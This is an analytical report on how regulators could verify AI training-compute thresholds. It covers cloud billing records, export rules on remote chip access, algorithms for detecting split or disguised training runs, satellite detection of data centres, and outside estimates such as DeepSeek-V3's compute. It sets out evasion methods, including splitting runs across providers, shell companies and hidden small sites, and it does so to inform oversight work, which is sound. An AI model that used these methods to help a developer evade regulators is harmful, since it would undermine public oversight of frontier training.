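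*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could also report how much compute was used in training and how the cluster was connected. These reports would show far more directly whether training crossed a compute threshold, but the hardware would have to do much more than send a signed reply to a ping. Providers that rent out chips already have records of who used them and for how long.

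## Using cloud providers' records to find split training runs

Cloud providers' billing records are a useful check on a developer's declared compute because the developer doesn't write them. They could also expose a developer that declared nothing. But a developer can split a training run among several accounts or companies so that each provider sees only part of it. A regulator would then have to combine the records to identify the full run.

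### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can probably work out what kind of job a customer is running, and how much compute it takes, without reading the customer's code or data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) builds on that work and lists the records involved.

| Record | Do providers have it? | What it helps to show |
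|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how long the customer had them | Yes, for reservations and billing | The most compute the job could have used |
| Traffic between servers, traffic in and out of the data centre, power | Yes, for monitoring equipment | Whether the chips worked together, and whether they served outside users |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory were | Some do | Utilisation |
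| Code, training data and settings | No, because collecting them would violate customers' privacy | What the job actually was |

A provider with the first and third kinds of record can apply the chip formula. The traffic helps distinguish training from other work. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work steadily for weeks and exchange huge amounts of data among themselves, but almost none with the internet. When a model is answering the public's questions, traffic rises and falls with the number of users.

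Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from ordinary use of a model. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning, or generating private synthetic data, looks much like answering users' questions, so a regulator who asked providers only about training jobs would get an incomplete figure for training compute.

Providers also can't confirm which data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a given safety test. Heim and colleagues think "confidential computing", in which secure hardware proves facts about a job without revealing its contents, might eventually let providers check both.

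### The plan to make providers keep and report records

Heim and colleagues want providers to verify who their customers are, keep records of large-scale use, and check those records against what customers tell regulators. In some cases, providers would also cut off customers who broke the rules. Airlines and banks similarly check identities, keep records and turn certain people away. The plan would supplement developers' own reports.

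In the United States, Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report any that trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A more recent bill would require less of providers. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Voluntary reports may help identify customers a provider already distrusts, but a regulator enforcing a compute threshold also needs to know about large customers that seem ordinary. The EU, Californian, South Korean and New York laws don't fill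 this gap because their main duties fall on developers.

### Rules on remote access in late 2026

The American rules that now require some cloud providers to investigate their customers come from export control. For years, these controls covered selling a chip but not renting out its use. BIS, the export-control agency, took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act. BIS then changed much of its position through a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026.

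An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule starts at roughly the scale that concerns a European regulator.

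The rule also makes some kinds of splitting harder. Data centres count together if they are networked to share work as a single whole. A data centre that begins serving such customers after it has bought its chips needs a licence too, and one that already served them has 90 days to get one, which means until 17 February 2027. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including on who owns or controls them indirectly. But the rule apparently doesn't add up what one customer rents from several unconnected operators. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, which gives a dishonest customer a convenient label for its work. (BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.)

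Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing chips, shows why BIS wanted the rule. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the same rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

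The rule leaves out most of the customers who matter for checking training thresholds. A German or Californian developer can rent any number of chips without triggering it. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate that the Chinese company ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, and some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business. Even at the low end, 10,000 chips running at twice the speed of an H100 could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

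An earlier rule comes closer to giving the government a list of cloud users. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must name the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. A regulator could learn from this who expects to use the chips, but not how much computing each user does.

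### How a developer could split a run

Seferis and Fist call splitting or disguising a training run "compute structuring", after a way of avoiding bank reports. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000. A developer could similarly split or disguise a training run so that no cloud provider sees a job big enough to report. This wouldn't change what the developer itself has to declare, because the laws count a model's total training compute wherever the training took place.

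In a sequential split, the developer trains the model on one account, saves it, and continues on another account or with another provider. In a parallel split, the developer trains copies of the model on several accounts at the same time, using different data for each, and regularly combines the results. In a disguised run, the developer makes training look like other computing work, such as answering users' questions or forecasting the weather.

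### Sorting the jobs

The first of Seferis and Fist's two algorithms decides which jobs might be training. For each job, the provider looks at the total number of operations, the speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers, meaning how much data they can exchange each second. It then works through these rules:

1. If the customer declares that the job is training, label it "training".
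2. If all three quantities reach their thresholds, label it "training".
3. If only one or two do, label it "potentially training".
4. If none does, label it "non-training".

For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first limit at 10^24 FLOP, so that a job counts even if it is a hundredth of a reportable run. They would set the speed limit low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years gives about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is roughly what 2,700 H100s deliver at 40% utilisation. The bandwidth limit would match the fast connections that large training runs use.

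The three-year figure comes from an assumption that developers want to finish training quickly. Seferis and Fist expect a developer to take 18 months at most, and they consider a model that takes three years or more "effectively safe" because the state of the art will have moved on. A patient developer could therefore stay under the speed limit, though its total compute would still accumulate.

They argue that a developer can disguise a training run only by adding activity. It can send fake internet traffic or run pointless calculations, but it can't remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that training needs, so the job still ends up in one of the suspicious groups. This argument is convincing but limited, because a large job answering users' questions can end up in those groups too, and the provider still has to find out which kind of job it is looking at.

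### Adding the jobs up

The second algorithm takes all of one customer's suspicious jobs, from every provider that shares its records, and looks for combinations that could be a single training run:

1. Add up jobs that follow one another.
2. Add up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. Add up combinations of the two.
4. Mark the customer for inspection if any combined total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed reaches the speed limit.

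Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn and achieves 40% utilisation.

| Job | Duration | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 59 days | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Provider B | 51 days | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Provider C | 51 days | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Together | 161 days | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

If providers report only jobs of 10^26 FLOP or more, they won't report any of these three. Each job uses at least 35 times the first algorithm's limit for total operations and runs at about seven times its speed limit. Each also has the fast connections that such a job needs, so the first algorithm classifies all three as training. The second algorithm adds up their operations, gets 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and flags the customer for inspection.

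A provider that doesn't know its chips' utilisation can overestimate a job's compute. If Provider A assumed that its chips ran at their theoretical peak, it would estimate the first job at 10^26 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^25 and report it immediately. That mistake would be harmless here, but the same assumption would make many smaller customers appear to exceed the threshold.

If the developer ran the three jobs at the same time, the algorithm would add them up only if it detected data passing between them. In ordinary training, copies of the model exchange roughly the model's size in data after every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication about 500-fold by combining the copies less often. A run of 500,000 steps would then need 1,000 exchanges. Over 100 days, the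 providers would see about 810 gigabytes leave each site every two and a half hours, which would be easy to spot if someone looked for it.

Those experiments used only four servers with eight chips each, and models of at most a billion parameters, so nobody can infer from them that the method works at 10^26 FLOP. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their search would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently. For example, a developer might train the separate experts of a mixture-of-experts model in different places and join them at the end. Researchers have tried this too, but well below the scale of the largest models. (Similar methods could spread a run over many small sites that the developer owns, where there are no cloud records at all.)

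### Shell companies and false alarms

The second algorithm works on one customer at a time, so if three companies with the same hidden owner each rented one of the jobs in the example, their totals would stay separate at 4, 3.5 and 3.5 × 10^25. The search therefore depends on know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and who controls it. Seferis and Fist list information that providers already hold, such as names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. These details may identify the person who opened the account without revealing who owns the company. Customers can also lie, as the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case suggest.

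As written, though, the algorithm would still catch the three shell companies, because it marks a customer for inspection if *either* the total *or* the speed is high enough, and 20,000 H100s are far above the speed limit. It would also mark any other customer with more than about 2,700 H100s, even one that rents them only for an afternoon. For the European threshold, the equivalent limit would be about 270 H100s, which a great many ordinary businesses could exceed.

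A regulator could shorten the list by requiring both a high total and a high speed, but the shell companies would then escape unless somebody discovered their common owner. Seferis and Fist prefer too many inspections to too few, and expect the extra inspections to be tolerable because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. That seems reasonable at 10^26 FLOP but is much harder to accept at 10^25.

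Adding up jobs also creates false alarms. A research group that rents 1,000 H100s continuously will pass 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days at 40% utilisation, even if it runs hundreds of unrelated experiments and never trains a large model. It is common to use chips mainly for experiments, which took up most of the Olmo 3 project's chip-hours.

Records of data transfers might connect shell companies without revealing their owner. In a sequential split, the second provider has to receive the partly trained model from the first. For a model with 405 billion parameters, at least 810 gigabytes would leave one account and arrive at another shortly before the next job started. Providers already record traffic in and out, so a regulator could search for matching transfers. But many honest customers download the same open-weight models, so a match would justify little more than asking questions.

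An inspector could then ask the customer for records such as checkpoints and data logs. A company that says it used the computing power to answer users' questions should be able to name the model it ran and show the users' traffic.

### How much of this would work in practice

Nobody knows how often the algorithms would be right. Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and report no trial on real jobs. Some cloud companies have published records of their workloads, which researchers have tried to classify automatically, but Seferis and Fist note that these datasets don't represent frontier training. A large provider could run a useful trial on its past records, since it knows which of its own jobs were training and could count the algorithms' mistakes.

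They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that all of them will share records. Contrary to what they say, the exact number seems to matter, because a developer who splits a run needs less compute from each provider. Heim and colleagues named nine leading companies with very large data centres. Megaspeed wasn't among them, despite its large reported chip imports. One missing provider can be enough to hide a run that exceeds the threshold. In the example, if Provider C withheld its records, the total would be 7.5 × 10^25 and the developer would appear to be under the threshold.

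Three of the nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent) are Chinese, so complete records would require cooperation between governments that are restricting each other's access to chips. Heim and colleagues warn that training may move to countries that don't take part.

Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use, so that a developer that owns its data centres can't escape them by not calling itself a customer. But the developer would be reporting on itself, so its records would be no more independent than the compute figure it declares.

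### Who would hold the pooled records

The records would be commercially sensitive even if they contained no code or data. A competitor could use them to learn when a company started and finished its largest training run, and how big it was. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with coded identifiers, and say providers could share the records with one another or with a central regulator.

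Coded identifiers give customers only limited anonymity. Few customers rent 20,000 chips at once, so people in the industry could often guess who the customer was. A customer's code also has to be the same at every provider so that its jobs can be added up, which means somebody must be able to match codes to companies.

Sharing records directly between providers looks worse than sending them to a public body. Google develops its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have close partnerships with developers, so each would receive details of its rivals' plans. A public body would have less reason to misuse them. It could collect only the dates, chip-hours, estimated operations and traffic totals for jobs above 10^24 FLOP, and leave the detailed logs with the providers until it had a reason to ask for them. It would need to keep the records for at least 18 months, the longest training run that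 Seferis and Fist expect. Otherwise, records of the first part of a split run might be deleted before records of the last part arrived.

Customers abroad may object to an American agency holding such records, and Heim and colleagues expect this could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments. If each government collected records only from providers on its own territory, a developer could split its training between countries so that each regulator would see only a run below the threshold.

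## Finding computing sites that nobody declared

A developer that trains a model on its own chips and tells no one leaves no cloud bill and no declared figure to check. But the chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can usually spot all three at a large site, and can make a fair estimate of how many chips it holds. Small sites are much harder to find, and a developer doesn't need a large one to exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

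### What a large site shows from outside

Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that, in combination, distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty that would restrict AI training, says large sites also have distinctive heat signatures. It adds that public satellite images already show the power lines leading to aluminium smelters, which need about as much electricity as large data centres.

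Analysts can convert what they see into a number of chips:

1. They count the cooling units and fans. A formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products gives the amount of heat this equipment can remove.
2. They subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the rest is roughly the power available to the computers.
3. They infer the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened, then divide the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

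Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

The guess about chip type can cause a larger error than the counting. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese site with Huawei chips at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. The figure is about 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2, xAI's Memphis site, which uses Nvidia chips. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of 2.5.

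Satellite images are most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts can follow land clearing, foundations and roofing from month to month, whereas a finished site changes little. In the United States, air-quality permits often list the number and size of a site's generators.

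### How well the estimates have held up

Colossus 2 is a good test because its owner later published figures. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, despite claims of a gigawatt. By June, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of computing and the gas turbines about 900 MW. A filing by SpaceX, whose AI business now owns the chips, implied at least 830 MW once the company finished the expansion it described. Epoch AI had the filing when it published its estimates, so the test wasn't blind, but the cooling and the turbines are separate evidence and gave similar results.

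Forecasts are less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted in November 2025 that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of total power in February 2026. Epoch AI's later figures suggest it did so between April and June.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but its errors can be much larger. It once misidentified the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Still, a regulator checking a training threshold rarely needs more precision than a factor of 1.4. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days, and with half as many chips it would still need less than a week.

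Images can also contradict what companies say. In April 2025 the data-centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures of a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's first Memphis site, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines, but the company had been offered permits for only 15.

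A regulator who searches only a utility's customer records can miss even a very large data centre if it generates its own power. Colossus 2, one of the largest data centres in the world, took no power from the local utility, according to Cleanview, a service that tracks data centre projects. It ran on its own turbines. Satellite images from May 2026 showed about 59 of them, with a capacity of around 1.3 gigawatts.

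### Sites that nobody has announced

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That figure would be a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch AI usually learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, social media posts or existing databases, then uses images and permits to confirm and measure them. For example, it found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that they were there. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

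*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before the usual detection methods fail, and concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conclusion rests on one study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The table combines the paper's descriptions of sites with the time each would need at 40% utilisation.

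| H100s | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant too large for the building | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | A large industrial site with its own substation | 3 days | 29 days |

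Satellites are a reasonable check on the 10^26 threshold, at least when a developer trains quickly, but a poor check on the European threshold of 10^25. About 3,250 H100s could reach the European threshold in 90 days, and they would draw only 3 or 4 MW.

Electricity records are not enough to find undeclared computing sites. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, chemical plants and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 MW. A site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

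All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A government could generate the power in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that some naval reactors produce more than the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, argue that underwater sites are a less likely hiding place because they are hard to maintain and easy to notice during construction.

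Chip ownership gives a rough upper limit on how much computing could be undeclared. Researchers could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's figures to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify most of the other owners and leave about a million chips unexplained. A million H100s could support about 30 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

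### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also divide one training run among many small sites of its own. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that this could defeat compute thresholds. Ball's main example was a know-your-customer check that applies only to large customers, which gives everyone else "precise instructions" for avoiding it. Ball wasn't sure such training would ever be possible, but thought some progress toward it was very likely because nearly all the major players in AI research would benefit. Ball didn't try to predict how far that progress would go.

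Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found in a simulation that a developer could cross each existing threshold using hardware below the sizes proposed for registration, for roughly $31 million at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at the Californian threshold of 10^26. The simulation extrapolates far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the Californian one.

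A dispersed run would also produce a much weaker model than an efficient run using the same compute. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run rated at 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The run's rated compute would exceed California's threshold, but the model would resemble one trained with compute just above Europe's threshold.

For now, developers have little reason to accept these drawbacks. None of the four laws with training thresholds makes owners register their computing clusters, so a developer gains nothing by staying below a registration size. Registration would make the method more attractive, so Rahman wants governments to plan for the method before they introduce registration.

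### Which countermeasures might work

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested any of these measures against a real dispersed training run.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
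| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Surprise inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry tracks individual chips, so it covers those in small buildings as well as large ones. Spreading training across many small sites is also inefficient and needs more chips in total, so the owner has more purchases to explain. The weak point is still older, untracked hardware, which a developer could use alongside its registered chips. States have more ways than companies to evade a registry, such as making their own chips.

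Koopmanschap and Barten also expect chip tracking to hold up better than searches for buildings as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. But they consider only technical feasibility, and the legal and commercial obstacles may well be harder to overcome.

Existing proposals use only speed to decide which clusters to register, and the strictest would register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Memory also matters because it determines how large a model a cluster can hold, and some chips have much more of it than others of similar speed. Rahman would therefore also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Rahman estimates this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

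Rahman rates the burden as low because a standard server with eight H100s stays below both limits. That reasoning is already out of date, since a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s, each more than twice as fast as an H100, exceeds the speed limit. A registry with these limits would soon include a great many universities and ordinary businesses, and regulators would have to decide which entries to examine further.

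Rahman rejects both traffic monitoring and speed caps, the two measures aimed at the connections between sites. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so network operators would have to recognise training traffic by its volume and route, and the volume can be small enough to pass for ordinary use. Capping internet speeds would seriously slow a private developer, but there are too many broadband customers to audit, so the cap would also have to limit households to far below their current speeds.

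### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

An operation with many sites needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. This is why Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly for use against companies. These programmes also need no new technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, because success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A technician who sees one room of servers may also not know that it is part of a larger training run, so probably only a small fraction of the staff could make a useful report.

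Rewards might persuade some potential whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties from their reports and protects them from retaliation. Rahman notes that the programme has recovered billions of dollars. Under California's SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same percentages would give a whistleblower at most $300,000, which may not be enough for someone risking a career at a leading AI company.

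SB 53 itself protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. It bars a developer from punishing employees who tell the authorities that it has broken the law or put the public in serious danger, but this covers only employees who assess or manage the developer's most serious safety risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A buyer or technician at a hidden site would usually fall outside the protected group and have to rely on California's general protections for employees.

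The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The programme would be part of BIS, the export-control agency, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists financial awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation among the Act's provisions.

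The Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* without opposition on 20 May 2026. The latest action listed on wtfvote.us is "held at the desk", meaning the House had received the bill but not yet sent it to a committee or voted on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to the site. The bill would cover smuggled chips but not an undeclared training run on chips that the developer had bought legally. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for such runs.

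### Surprise inspections and money trails

A surprise inspection, which arms-control specialists call a challenge inspection, is a short-notice visit to a known or suspected site. Rahman thinks these visits would work well against training dispersed across sites, because evidence from one site could expose the rest. Inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, since training might continue at the others after they found one.

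The usual precedent is nuclear arms control. Under a treaty in force from 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear facilities. This shows that even rivals can accept inspectors at very sensitive sites. But the inspectors visited sites the two governments had declared, so the treaty is weaker evidence that inspections can find undeclared ones.

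Inspectors who visited data centres at random would have little chance of finding a hidden training run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. If 100 out of 30,000 belonged to a hidden training run, inspectors would need about 900 random visits for a 95% chance of reaching one. At 18 visits a year, that would take 50 years. The hidden sites might also be missing from any list of data centres, so inspectors need a lead first.

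Financial investigators could help find undeclared sites. Rahman compares dispersed training to splitting bank deposits, which investigators already know how to detect, and argues that private companies can't easily hide purchases on this scale. The argument is convincing for $3.8 billion of hardware but much less so for $31 million. The smugglers in the Houston case handled at least $160 million of chips, and agents found one of their shipments through a tip from a logistics company.

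Looking for several weak signs in the same place may work better. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal modelled on anti-money-laundering checks, would link building permits, electricity demand, job advertisements, water use and satellite images. A jump in a warehouse's electricity use is unremarkable on its own, but the site becomes worth a visit if its tenant has also advertised for data-centre engineers and has no obvious product.

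### Combining independent checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for large-scale AI computing:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer, if fully developed, could provide evidence of compliance on its own, so a developer would have to defeat all of them to escape detection. Satellite images are only a supplement because they are easier to evade.

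The benefit of combining checks depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a hidden site half the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But a small, loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, in which case using both would add little to using one. Chip tracking and financial records complement whistleblowers better because they don't rely on anyone inside the company talking.

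The three technical layers are also far from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get round them until researchers make substantial progress, while the three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart similarly rate human sources as highly feasible within a year. A device that intercepts data or measures power also has to be installed somewhere, so it can't by itself reveal a building that nobody knows about.

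Ball's argument therefore works well against a rule based only on the size of each site or customer, but less well against a regulator who follows chips, money and people, because splitting a training run among more sites usually requires more of all three. Scher and Thiergart partly agree with Ball, since they think regulators may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They propose tracking the chips themselves, and using physical inspections where the technology isn't ready. That would require a registry of domestic as well as exported chips, which no government has built.

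## Estimating a public model's training compute from outside

Even if a developer can hide the data centre where it trained a model, outsiders can still examine the model once it is on sale. If the developer publishes no compute figure, they can estimate one from its other disclosures, or from the model's price, speed and test scores. Epoch AI does this for a public database of more than 3,700 models, which it last updated on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI scaling* page.

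According to *Estimation*, part of Epoch AI's database documentation, Epoch AI uses the developer's reported training compute when available. Otherwise, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and data. If it can't, it estimates compute from the hardware, or from test scores when details of both are scarce. Each record has a confidence label that gives a 90% range, which is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative".

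Epoch AI labels each figure by how much it had to guess, so a figure that comes directly from the developer would get the best label even if it were false. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately, whereas the European Commission counts it towards the total, so a regulator can't take the legal figure directly from the database.

### Published parameters, tokens and chip-hours

The best outside estimate usually comes from the parameter formula, which uses only the number of active parameters and training tokens. The formula's built-in error is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, leaving out attention lowered the result by about 6%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters without relying on the developer's claims, but can't count its training tokens.

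Selective disclosure causes larger errors in compute estimates than the formula itself does. A developer might publish the size of its dataset but not how many times it trained the model on that data, and a second pass doubles the compute. It might give the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model but not the active ones, or leave out the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI Models* also mentions vaguer statements, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

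The start-up Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2. For the next version, Inflection-2.5, it said only that it had used 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. Epoch AI entered 10^25 instead, because Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on a range of tests and so had probably used at least as much compute. This is a fairly weak reason, since better training methods could also explain the improvement.

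Chip-hours are nearly as useful as parameters and tokens, but the outsider also needs the chip type, number format and utilisation. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30% to 50% for large training runs, so an estimate that assumes 40% will usually be within about a quarter of the true figure. A missing detail can cause a larger error. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 chip but omits the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

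A regulator who trusts the reported chip-hours can sometimes tell that a model is below a compute threshold without knowing the chips' utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of mixture-of-experts models, reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, and 7.1 × 10^23 if its chips had run at their theoretical peak throughout. Those figures imply a utilisation of about 65%, which is surprisingly high. But even at full speed, the chips would have done only a fourteenth of the work needed to reach the European threshold.

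### DeepSeek-V3, worked through

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, for outsiders to try both formulas. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported 2.79 million hours on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same 16-bit peak speed. At that peak, the chips could have performed:

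(2.79 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of 33%, which is within Epoch AI's usual range. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Against that peak, utilisation would be about 17%.)

This agreement makes DeepSeek's account plausible. If the company had carelessly made up one of the numbers, the implied utilisation could easily have been 5% or 150%. But the token count and the chip-hours both come from DeepSeek, and dividing both by three would still give 33%. Outsiders can check only the parameter count, because anyone can download the model.

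DeepSeek could have hidden a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but only by understating its figures by far more than rounding would explain. By the same arithmetic, such a run with 37 billion active parameters would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek reported. At the same utilisation, DeepSeek would also have had to conceal about 5.7 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek's figure covers the final training run. It leaves out the training of R1, V3's teacher, as well as earlier research and experiments, most of which the European count would also leave out. An estimate for a reasoning model built on V3 has to add that model's later training. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online forum discussion, gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the pre-training alone of DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has the same 37 billion active parameters as V3.

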